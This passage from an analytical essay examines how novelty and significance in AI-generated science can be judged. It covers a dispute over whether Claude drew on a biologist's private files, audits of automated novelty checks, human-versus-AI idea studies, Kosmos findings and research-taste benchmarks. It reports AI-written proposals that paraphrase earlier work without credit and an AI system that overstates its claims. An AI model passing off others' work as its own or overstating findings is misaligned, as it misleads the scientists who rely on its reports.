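Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his team at the University of Copenhagen had already found it. He says he described the system in 2022, according to Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026). The team hadn't published, but Mestre had used Claude heavily in his work. Recul reports that he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that Claude could also access some of his team's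 shared files and messages, and that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not only similar proteins.

According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on what users type, and that its biologists had no access to such records. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't tell whether Claude drew on it.

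Anthropic's reply and Mestre's complaint can both be true, because they refer to different communities. Anthropic's is the readers of published science. Mestre's is anyone at all who knew. Set beside the earlier cases, the ART system looks most like the encryption method:

| Case | Did anyone already know? | Was it in the public record? | Did the experts who could use it know? |
|---|---|---|---|
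| Mendel's theory, in 1899 | Few people, if any | Yes | No |
| Cocks's encryption method, in 1976 | Yes, at GCHQ | No | Not outside the agencies |
| The ten Erdős problems, in September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Some did, but Bloom did not |
| The ART system, before Anthropic's announcement | Yes, by Mestre's account | No, as far as Anthropic knows | Only Mestre's team, by his account |

The public record is the right standard for deciding whether Anthropic added to shared knowledge, because other biologists could not have used the ART system in August 2026 and can study it now. The public record is also the only standard a researcher can apply in practice. Claude's agent searched the literature, which is the check that Weil's post needed, but no such search could have found Mestre's drafts.

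That does not fully answer the complaint. Suppose Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's files. The announcement would still have told the public something new, but Claude would have passed on Mestre's discovery, much as GPT-5 passed on other people's proofs. One important difference is that the mathematicians who wrote the Erdős papers had chosen to publish, and Mestre had not. A claim to have discovered something therefore needs evidence of where the result came from, as well as evidence that nobody had published it. For a human scientist, notebooks and colleagues' memories can often supply this. When many rival laboratories use an AI every day, outsiders depend heavily on what the company says about its training data and its records of what the agents read.

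Mestre also told Sabah that he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had worked independently of his team, because people had given it a narrow biological problem and data that experts had already processed. Some philosophers would go further and say that a machine's results can't be very new if scientists' existing ideas went into its design. Champion replies that people can know how to identify a thing without understanding it. For example, seismologists can label every earthquake in a data set as a main shock or an aftershock and still learn from a model that they were wrong about how the two are related. Similarly, biologists told Claude to look for reverse transcriptases, but that doesn't make the array beside one of them any less new. Mestre makes a good point about how much of the work Claude did by itself, but that is a separate question from novelty.

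If Mestre's team publishes its dated analyses, other biologists could compare the genes to see whether the two groups found the same system. They could then tell who knew about it first, but not whether Claude found it independently.

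## Can novelty be measured, and how new are the results AI produces?

Before Claude's agent reported the repeating pattern in viruses, it searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Most systems that generate research ideas now run an automatic novelty check to help decide which ideas get computing time and human attention. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, audited seven of these checks. Several rejected many ideas that researchers went on to publish, while others passed most of the disguised copies of existing papers that the team had planted. Novelty is hard to measure partly because "new" can mean several things, and each measure leaves some of them out.

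### Improbable or informative?

Information theory supplies two measures of surprise. The surprisal of an observation depends only on how improbable it was. An observation with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes someone's beliefs. To calculate it, we multiply each hypothesis's new probability by the log₂ of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then add up the results.

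Suppose the epidemiologist in the hospital example thinks there is a 50% chance that the blood-pressure drug protects bones. She gets records from a hospital that accounts well for differences between patients, so a misleading result is less likely than before. She notices that patients who took the drug had fewer fractures and that the total number of patients ends in a 7.

| | Observation A: fewer fractures | Observation B: total ends in 7 |
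|---|---|---|
| Probability if the drug protects bones | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability if it doesn't | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall probability | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Surprisal | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Her confidence in the drug afterwards | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The overall probability of seeing fewer fractures was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the observation raises her confidence to 0.9. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The final digit was much less probable, but equally improbable under both hypotheses, so it gives her no evidence about the drug. Any large data set contains many such facts, and a program that looked for high surprisal would report a lot of them.

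Bayesian surprise avoids this problem but has others. It doesn't account for hypotheses that nobody has thought of. A false result that people believe can score as highly as a true one. A result that everyone expected scores almost nothing, however hard it was to establish. A mathematician who was 99% sure of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, and certain afterwards, would have gained less than 0.02 bits.

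The measure has worked in at least one creative task. Krenn and Champion describe IBM's 2013 Chef Watson program, which estimated how much an unfamiliar dish would change the general pattern of known recipes and combined this with a prediction of how pleasant it would taste. Chefs judged many of the resulting recipes both novel and pleasant. The method suits cooking because a large collection of recipes approximates reasonably well what cooks already know. It is much harder to write down what a scientific community believes and how strongly.

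### Distance from earlier work

Another approach is to compare a new text with older ones. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance from a proposal to the nearest earlier paper is its novelty score. A knowledge graph can be used in a similar way. It links concepts that researchers have already connected, and an idea counts as new if it joins two concepts that have no link, as Arrowsmith did with magnesium and migraine.

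These scores take little compute, but distance is a poor guide to importance. Krenn and Champion point out that a tiny modification of a system can have severe consequences, and a description of the modified system might be very close to a description of the old one. A nonsensical description can also be far from all the others.

Bibliometric measures of novelty give a high score to a paper that cites works other authors have rarely or never cited together. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers have often checked these measures against expert opinion and later impact. But the measures can't score an idea until someone has written a list of references, and an unusual list may only show that the author reads widely.

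Novelty measures that reward unusual combinations might also favour AI, because language models already tend to combine existing ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared published papers with ideas that language models produced from the same earlier work. The models' ideas clustered around connecting topics and synthesising methods, while the human papers showed a wider range of ways to find and fill research gaps.

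### Five kinds of strong novelty

A single score also hides differences between kinds of novelty. Champion describes five that can have a large effect on science, with examples from computer-aided research:

- Surprise changes what experts expect to be useful. Krenn's group thought that two crystals could produce entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, until its search program found a design that produced ten.
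- Blindness reduction makes experts less uncertain about whether an idea is useful. A neural network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with a score of 0.849, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing theory scored 0.583, so seismologists learned that there was much more to explain.
- Removing deep ignorance makes people aware of a truth they had never considered. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model on more than 50,000 arrests in North Carolina to predict which defendants judges would detain before trial. People who compared artificial mug shots noticed that the model expected judges to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced.
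- Conceptual change alters the ideas that scientists use to describe and explain things.
- Learning independently of local theory means finding a pattern without relying on the theory that normally defines or explains the phenomenon. Astronomers used a program to group galaxies by 49 observed attributes, and it produced ten new classes.

Krenn and Champion say that current AI already achieves many of these, but they treat conceptual change only as a possibility. Champion's account responds to more sceptical philosophers. Emanuele Ratti argued in 2020 that machine learning in molecular biology can add a model to an existing family but can't change biologists' basic concepts. Biologists use those concepts to label the training data or interpret the output, and use existing theory to decide whether an unexpected output is reliable. Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep learning might prompt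 radical conceptual change, but that where there is little theory, people would need the right unusual ideas to interpret what the network had found.

Champion answers that both philosophers concentrate on conceptual change and overlook other ways of advancing science. Champion also thinks researchers must find out by experiment how much a network's built-in assumptions limit what it can learn. This is a good reply to the claim that AI's results can't be very new, but it shows less about what machines can do alone, because Champion deliberately includes what people and machines learn together. The program that found the tenth dimension used a search procedure, not machine learning, and Krenn's group had to work out for itself where that dimension came from.

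### Asking a language model

Many novelty checks rely only on a language model's judgment, sometimes without looking anything up. In *InsightPro* (2026), judges score an idea's "conceptual novelty" by whether it offers an inspiring new perspective, without searching the literature. A separate score for the idea's contribution does require a comparison with earlier work. Separating the two scores makes sense, but an idea published years ago could still earn full marks for conceptual novelty.

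To test such checks, Liu and colleagues started with 95 AI papers that first appeared after March 2026, too late to be in the judging model's training data. A language model rewrote each paper as four research proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last, for a total of 380. The checks compared each proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers. A check should have rejected the proposal if the pool included the original paper and passed it if the team had removed the original. The team also assembled 400 AI-generated ideas that were missing from earlier papers but that researchers later published, at least in part, and a good check would pass those too.

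| Check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ClaimNov, the team's own check, picks out a few claims from each proposal, looks for earlier papers that cover them, and gives the evidence to a language model for a verdict. When the team inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov still passed 91 of them, and CoI-Agent passed 76. Under a stricter rule, which failed a proposal if earlier work covered any central claim, ClaimNov rejected 56.8% of the ideas that were later published, up from 1.5%. Most good papers contain something old, so it is more useful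 to ask which of a paper's claims are new than to ask whether the whole paper is new.

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI scientists largely fail to identify what is new. That slightly underrates CoI-Agent, which did about as well as ClaimNov on whole proposals. But the audit was too easy in one respect, because it gave each check a short list of papers that already included the relevant one. The Erdős problems showed that finding the relevant paper can be the hard part.

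Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, found that an AI judge's verdict on novelty can depend heavily on how the question is worded. They took highly rated submissions to the major AI conference ICLR 2026 that reviewers had praised for their originality, and paired each with an AI-generated idea from the same area. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another asked only which idea was novel. Switching between the prompts changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this is a problem regardless of which ideas were more novel.

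Giving the judges related papers helped less than the better wording did, and it sometimes made their judgements worse. One judge accepted an idea that combined two concepts, then dismissed it after reading papers that presented each concept separately. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that one specialised checker did better, with about 81% accuracy, but it was tested on only 32 ideas.

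Sternlicht and colleagues also asked a computer science professor to compare 30 of the pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. The professor preferred the human idea every time and thought none of the AI ideas were novel. This isn't a fair test of what AI can do, because the team deliberately used an older model with no access to the literature and mostly picked pairs that its strongest judge had got wrong.

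Checking whether AI-generated ideas match papers that appear later favours predictable ideas, because other people are likely to have them soon. Mendel's theory would have failed this test for 34 years. *HindSight* (2026) used the test and found that ideas a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers, with a correlation of −0.29. Language models may overrate ideas that merely sound novel, but the test's bias could also explain the result. Liu and colleagues' set of later-published ideas has the same bias.

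### Human and AI ideas compared

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of AI and expert research ideas. Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas were AI-generated gave those ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained statistically significant when the team averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer.

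*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* points out that the contest was uneven. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted those it ranked highest, while each person submitted one. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the middle of their past ideas. The agent was also less inventive than the total suggests, since all but about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

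The reviewers' judgements were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each placed near the top and bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Reviewers also tended to give high novelty scores to the ideas that excited them, although an idea can have either quality without the other.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each spent about 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. A new group of reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

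| Average novelty score (out of 10) | As a proposal | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas, which eliminated the AI ideas' lead. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that small gap could easily be due to chance.

It is odd that the novelty scores fell, because running an experiment doesn't change what other people had already published. The original reviewers were probably scoring, in part, how promising an idea sounded. The later reviewers could see results, and they complained about weak performance and missing comparisons with other methods. New papers published in the meantime are a less likely explanation, because they would have made the human ideas look dated as well. Both experiments give us reason to distrust novelty scores for ideas that nobody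 has tried, but they don't show how good current models' ideas are, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old.

Reviewers may also miss a source that a search would have found. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to search for similar existing work. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed substantially from it. The original authors confirmed the resemblance. None of the copied documents acknowledged its source, and automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch them.

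We can't tell from the 24% figure whether AI copies more than people do, because that would require the same search on human proposals. The figure may also be too low, since an expert who finds no source may have missed one.

### What Kosmos found

Much of the evidence so far concerns untested ideas, but *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports findings from real data. The Kosmos system, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a broad objective, then analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The team highlights seven findings, of which three matched existing work and four were, in its view, new.

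| Finding | How it relates to earlier work |
|---|---|
| Cooling a mouse's brain mainly affects how it processes nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA | Matches a result that was unpublished at the time |
| Humidity during heating is critical to the performance of a type of solar cell | Matches a preprint |
| The number of connections per neuron follows the same kind of skewed distribution in several species | Matches a preprint |
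| High levels of the protein SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart | Adds support to a known link |
| A genetic variant may protect against type 2 diabetes by affecting the gene SSR1 | Adds support to earlier findings |
| A statistical method can estimate when a process fails as Alzheimer's disease develops | Applies a common technique in a new setting |
| Some ageing neurons may become targets for immune cells because they lose certain enzymes | Proposes a new mechanism |

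The matches are useful tests because people had already reached the same answers. In the mouse study, Kosmos's estimates of how much the main chemicals changed were almost identical to the researchers'. The neuron result is less clear because the preprint was already online and could have been in the training data. The team therefore repeated the run with models that predated the preprint and got the same main findings.

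Sorting whole findings into old and new hides some detail. The solar-cell run mostly repeated known results, but it also found that the cells' current falls steadily as the amount of solvent vapour rises, which nobody had reported. The researchers later confirmed this. The SOD2 finding is less new than its place in the list suggests. The collaborators' unpublished analysis pointed to the same protein, and 31 of the 32 proteins it identified were also on Kosmos's list. If the collaborators had their result before Kosmos did, the SOD2 finding was as much a reproduction as the mouse study.

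Expert scientists also checked 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports. They found that 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the evidence. Inaccurate interpretation is a serious weakness in a system meant to make discoveries, because a new mechanism is always partly an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and that there is no reliable automatic method for assessing whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

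The finding about ageing neurons has the best claim to be new, because the researchers who collected and first analysed the data had missed it. Kosmos found that as mice age, neurons in a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early make less of the enzymes called flippases. Flippases keep a particular fat on the inside of the cell's outer membrane. When this fat reaches the outside, it acts as an "eat-me" signal to immune cells. The team saw the same pattern in a second set of mouse data, and a comparable one in brain tissue from people in the early stages of Alzheimer's. This evidence all concerns gene activity, so biologists still have to show that the fat reaches the surface of these neurons and that immune cells destroy them because of it.

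## Must research matter to society?

If biologists confirm Kosmos's finding about ageing neurons, it could matter to millions of people with Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos's finding that a type of solar cell produces less current as the solvent vapour increases will interest a few laboratories. Both findings appeared to be new. Whether their importance affects what counts as research depends partly on how we read the phrase "for certain society" in Takagi's definition.

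### Two meanings of "for society"

The phrase could mean that the knowledge must be new to the society, or that it must be valuable to the society. A report on the known causes of migraine may be valuable to the person who asked for it, but it contains nothing new to neurologists. The exact number of grains in a jar of sand is new to everyone, but hardly anyone wants to know it.

Takagi argues only for the first meaning, since something can be unknown only to someone. Takagi brings in value later, when discussing how researchers choose their questions. People don't turn every gap in their knowledge into a question, because some gaps seem more important or interesting than others. Takagi calls knowledge itself "value-neutral" and thinks its users give it whatever value it has.

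Takagi sometimes conflates the two meanings. In one passage, machines recognise what is unknown to people so that the new knowledge will be "beneficial to humans". But recognising unknowns ensures only that the result is new to people, who may not benefit from it.

Takagi also calls the criteria for value "subjective and arbitrary". They depend on people's interests, but "arbitrary" is too strong. Someone with brittle bones has an obvious reason to care whether a drug prevents fractures, and no similar reason to care about the sand.

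### The case for requiring significance

A one-litre jar of medium sand holds roughly nine million grains. Someone who carefully counted one grain a second without a break would finish in about three and a half months, with a justified true belief that nobody had held before. The supply of such facts is endless, so scientists who aimed only at new knowledge could keep producing it forever without finding out anything that anyone wanted to know.

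Counting or measuring grains of sand is worthwhile when it helps to answer a question that somebody has a reason to ask. In the third century BC, Archimedes estimated how many grains would fill the universe in order to show that he could name numbers far larger than the Greek system allowed. Geologists measure grains to work out how a beach will erode.

Scarcity makes the problem practical. Money and skilled people that go to one project can't go to another, and much of the money comes from taxpayers, who can fairly ask what they are paying for. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, proposed a way to choose between whole fields in his 1963 article "Criteria for Scientific Choice". He started with two internal criteria, which specialists in a field can judge for themselves: whether the field is ready for rapid progress, and whether its scientists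 are competent. A field can pass both tests and still not deserve the money. Weinberg therefore added three external criteria:

- Technological merit is the value of the technology that the work would support.
- Scientific merit is how much the work would help neighbouring fields.
- Social merit is what the work would do for human welfare and shared values.

Weinberg rated molecular biology very highly by these standards. He thought high-energy physics had excellent scientists but would do little for other sciences or for practical life. Physicists disagreed, but his reason for looking outside the field is hard to dismiss. People who have spent their careers on a subject have already decided it is worth studying, so they are poorly placed to say whether society should pay for more of it.

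The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives the wider public a larger role. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he compares science to map-making. No map shows everything, and a good one shows what its users need, so a map of the London Underground can distort distances and leave out the streets. Similarly, Kitcher thinks that science should look for significant truths, and that significance depends on human interests. He includes curiosity among those interests, so a discovery about distant galaxies can be significant without being useful.

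Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its priorities match those an ideal discussion would produce. In that discussion, representatives of a society's different perspectives would first learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve. They would then learn about one another's needs, revise their preferences and try to agree on which questions matter most. Experts would estimate the chances of answering those questions, and the group would settle on a research budget. Kitcher rejected a simple vote on grants because people who know nothing about a field may reject work they would support if they understood it.

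Nobody has held a discussion like this, and Kitcher offers it mainly as a standard for judging what institutions do now. It can still support definite criticisms. In 2004, he and James Flory argued that medical research badly neglects the diseases of poor countries. Representatives of the whole world would be unlikely to agree to that division of effort. The standard is less helpful when even experts can't say what a project might lead to.

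### The case for leaving scientists alone

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected to directing science towards social goals long before Kitcher wrote. In 1935 the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told him that science for its own sake would disappear under socialism, because scientists would naturally turn to the problems of the current Five-Year Plan. Polanyi spent much of the next three decades arguing against planned science.

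In his best-known argument, from "The Republic of Science" (1962), he compares scientists to people working together on a huge jigsaw puzzle. If a supervisor assigned each of them a task in advance, they would make little progress, because nobody can foresee which pieces will fit. They do much better if everyone can see the whole table and respond whenever someone places a piece. Scientists coordinate the same way, by reading one another's results and choosing the problem that now looks most promising for someone with their skills. No central authority could know enough to make all these choices for them.

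Polanyi wanted scientists to judge a contribution by its plausibility, originality and scientific value. Scientific value depended on the contribution's accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and the interest of its subject. No scientist can judge every field, but each can judge fields close to their own, and these overlapping judgements keep standards roughly equal across science. Counting sand would fail by Polanyi's standards too. He disagrees with Weinberg and Kitcher about who should judge significance.

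The jigsaw analogy is a good argument for letting researchers choose their own methods, but a weaker one for letting them choose their own goals. It explains why people working on a puzzle should choose their own next piece, but it assumes that somebody has already chosen the puzzle. A public that pays for research could reasonably prefer work on malaria and still let researchers decide how to do it.

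Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, argued differently in his 1939 essay "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". He recalls asking the businessman George Eastman whom he considered the most useful scientific worker in the world. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had worked out and demonstrated the physics of radio waves with no practical aim. Flexner thought that after their work, someone was bound to invent the radio.

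Experts have often failed to foresee the uses of research. In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what practical use the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs that August. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for relativity or number theory. Number theory later became the basis of the encryption method that Cocks found at GCHQ and the MIT team found again.

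These stories are memorable partly because they are unusual. People rarely write about useless work that stayed useless. Studies that look back from successful technologies disagree about how much undirected research contributed. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced ten major advances in heart and lung medicine to 529 key articles, and found that 41% of them reported work with no clinical aim at the time. Project Hindsight, a US Defense Department study in the 1960s, examined about 700 research contributions to 20 weapons systems and attributed only 0.3% to undirected science. But it mostly looked at work done since 1945, and undirected science can take longer than that to find a use, as Maxwell's equations did before they led to radio. Neither study followed ordinary projects forward to see how many came to nothing, which is what a funder would most like to know.

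Flexner thought satisfying curiosity was reason enough to do research, even if it never led to anything useful. He denied that everything in a laboratory would turn out to be practical and said he would rather abolish the word "use". Kitcher can accept much of this, since he counts curiosity as an interest, but he would ask whose curiosity it is and how much of the budget it deserves.

### Can worthless research still be research?

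Weinberg, Kitcher, Polanyi and Flexner all argued about which research people should do or pay for. None of them needed to include significance in the definition of research. This suggests a compromise in which work without significance can still be research, but it is bad research.

Two arguments support the compromise. People often complain that a piece of research was pointless, which would make no sense if pointless work couldn't be research. Whether work counts as research also shouldn't change over time, as its significance does. Mendel had done his research by 1866, though few biologists saw the point of it before 1900.

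Medical ethics gives a stronger reason to leave value out of the definition. In 2000 the bioethicists Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady listed social or scientific value as the first of seven requirements for ethical clinical research, because nobody should expose volunteers to risk for a worthless answer. If value were part of the definition, a company running a trial that could never tell doctors anything useful could argue that the trial wasn't research and that the rules protecting volunteers didn't apply, even though its volunteers would need those rules as much as any others.

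A harder test for the compromise is a program that multiplies random pairs of 50-digit numbers and saves the answers. Almost every product is new to humanity, and the program's reliability justifies believing it. By Takagi's definition, anyone who runs it to produce those answers is apparently doing research, though very bad research. That seems wrong, probably because nobody wants to know the answers. The work is also routine, but that doesn't fully explain the problem, since plenty of good research includes long stretches of routine work.

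Takagi's account of questions can fix this. To ask a question, a researcher has to notice a gap and decide it is worth filling. So research requires someone to think the answer is worth having, though that person may be badly mistaken. The multiplication program fails this test if nobody cares about any of its answers. A hobbyist who counts the grains in a jar of sand out of curiosity passes, and so does the company with the useless trial if it wants the result. This requirement is much weaker than requiring value to society, and it doesn't depend on what happens later.

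### Choosing questions

Researchers who want to do better than the sand-counter need some way to compare questions. A common checklist in medicine is FINER, from the textbook *Designing Clinical Research* by Stephen Hulley and colleagues. In the hospital example, the epidemiologist could apply it to the question of whether the blood-pressure drug prevents hip fractures:

| Criterion | What she would ask |
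|---|---|
| Feasible | Do the records cover enough patients and fractures, and can the team afford the work? |
| Interesting | Do she and her colleagues want to know the answer? |
| Novel | Would the answer confirm, contradict or extend earlier findings? |
| Ethical | Would an ethics board approve the study? |
| Relevant | Could the answer change treatment, health policy or later research? |

The question about sand is feasible, novel and ethical, but not interesting or relevant. Novelty is only one of the five criteria, and that criterion allows replication. The checklist has no rule for weighing the criteria against one another, although they often conflict. Takagi cites Mats Alvesson and Jörgen Sandberg's view that the best questions challenge common assumptions. Such questions may be especially difficult to answer with existing methods.

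An AI could estimate feasibility from past projects and search the literature for earlier answers. Interest and relevance are harder to program. Krenn and Champion describe one attempt to give machines curiosity by rewarding an agent in a video game for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. Agents with this reward can learn to play many games without seeing the score. But unpredictable things aren't always worth exploring. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent learned to find its way through the maze much more slowly because the screen always showed something unpredictable.

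Hiroaki Kitano, who proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, thinks picking the best questions should be less of a priority for machines. Takagi reports that he contrasts value-driven science, in which people use their own values to select questions and hypotheses, with exploration-driven science, which searches as widely as possible, and that he favours more of the latter. He has a point, because people have often been wrong about what is important, and a machine that tests everything can't overlook a discovery like Mendel's.

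Testing everything is only practical when tests take few resources, though. Suppose the hospital's agent checks 2,000 drugs against 10,000 diagnoses, which makes 20 million pairs. Even if none of the drugs had any effect, a test with the usual 5% false positive rate would flag about a million pairs. A stricter test would flag fewer but would also miss some real effects. The hospital couldn't run a clinical trial on every flagged pair, so somebody would have to choose which ones to pursue. If the agent also tried every combination of three drugs, it would have 1.3 billion combinations to check against each diagnosis.

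Exploration also starts from a choice, since somebody decided to search drugs and diagnoses rather than the contents of sand jars. Takagi accepts that no search can be completely value-neutral and takes from Kitano the lesson that science should use a wider range of criteria. That is more realistic than using none, and it makes the quality of a machine's judgement more important.

### How well AI judges which ideas are worth pursuing

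Krenn's group tested whether an AI could produce ideas that scientists would care about. Its system, SciMuse, used a language model to suggest research projects, and 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,400 of its suggestions. Khosrowi reports in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that the leaders gave nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave 394 of them, about 9%, the top score. The group then trained two systems to predict the ratings, which could help when experts are too busy or expensive to ask.

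These scores are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how the leaders would have rated suggestions from a good colleague. An idea can also interest a scientist without being worth pursuing. And a system might predict ratings without helping us understand the reasons for them. Psychologists often say that people find something interesting when it is new and complex but seems understandable. Krenn and Champion admit that, even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

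Google's AI co-scientist compares its hypotheses against one another and shows the user the best ones. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it about a mechanism by which genes move between bacteria, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer they had confirmed by experiment but not yet published. Because the researchers had chosen the question, this tested whether the system could pick a good answer but not whether it could pick a question worth asking.

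Other tests compare AI proposals with what scientists went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited in 2026, and 18% at matching their ideas. The models could identify a community's topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. *TastyBench*, an earlier project, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, though the team suspected that citations were a flawed measure of research taste.

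Both tests reward a model for agreeing with most scientists. Khosrowi calls it a fallacy to conclude that research is worth doing because scientists are likely to do it. A paper may combine two ideas because they fit well together, or because two famous institutions had money for both. A system trained on published papers will learn both patterns.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experts to judge research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team used these scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside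 that researcher's discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, since flipping a coin for every pair would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. The result is even less certain because some proposals appear in several pairs.

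In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The other two models scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, a score below 50% may be bad luck.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of the proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Giving models examples of the researchers' choices helped some of them, but they often seemed to be learning which techniques particular researchers liked.

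A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers did have only about six minutes for each proposal before the discussions began. At that stage, before any filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. So 77% is the rate at which experts agreed on fairly clear cases, after they had a chance to correct their mistakes. It would be wrong to expect any judge, human or machine, to reach that figure on an ordinary pair of proposals.

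Baig and colleagues also analysed why the researchers disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, finding its text confusing or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A better-informed machine could help with the first two kinds of disagreement, but it couldn't settle the third through knowledge alone, because the researchers had different priorities.

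### When scientists follow the machine's advice

Khosrowi has four concerns about systems that predict discoveries or recommend research. One is that it is often unclear what these systems are really predicting, and this concern includes the fallacy of treating likely research as worthwhile.

A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose a popular system forecasts that many chemists will soon study a certain material. Chemists who trust it may rush to do so, making the forecast come true whether or not the material was promising. Others may avoid the material because they expect too much competition. Testing the system's accuracy on past papers can't reveal this effect, since nobody who wrote those papers had seen the forecasts. Once scientists follow its forecasts, high accuracy may only show that the system is influential.

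Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that such advice could have, which fit into a table:

| | Scientists would pursue it without AI | Scientists would not pursue it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worth pursuing | AI may speed it up, or draw people away from it | AI may open it up |
| Not worth pursuing | AI may stop people wasting time on it | AI may lead people into it |

Finding out which effects are most common requires knowing what scientists would have done without the advice. Khosrowi suggests using simulations and experiments. For example, a funding agency could give the recommendations to a random half of its applicants and compare the projects that the two halves proposed. The agency would still have to judge which projects were worth pursuing, which is what the system was supposed to help it do.

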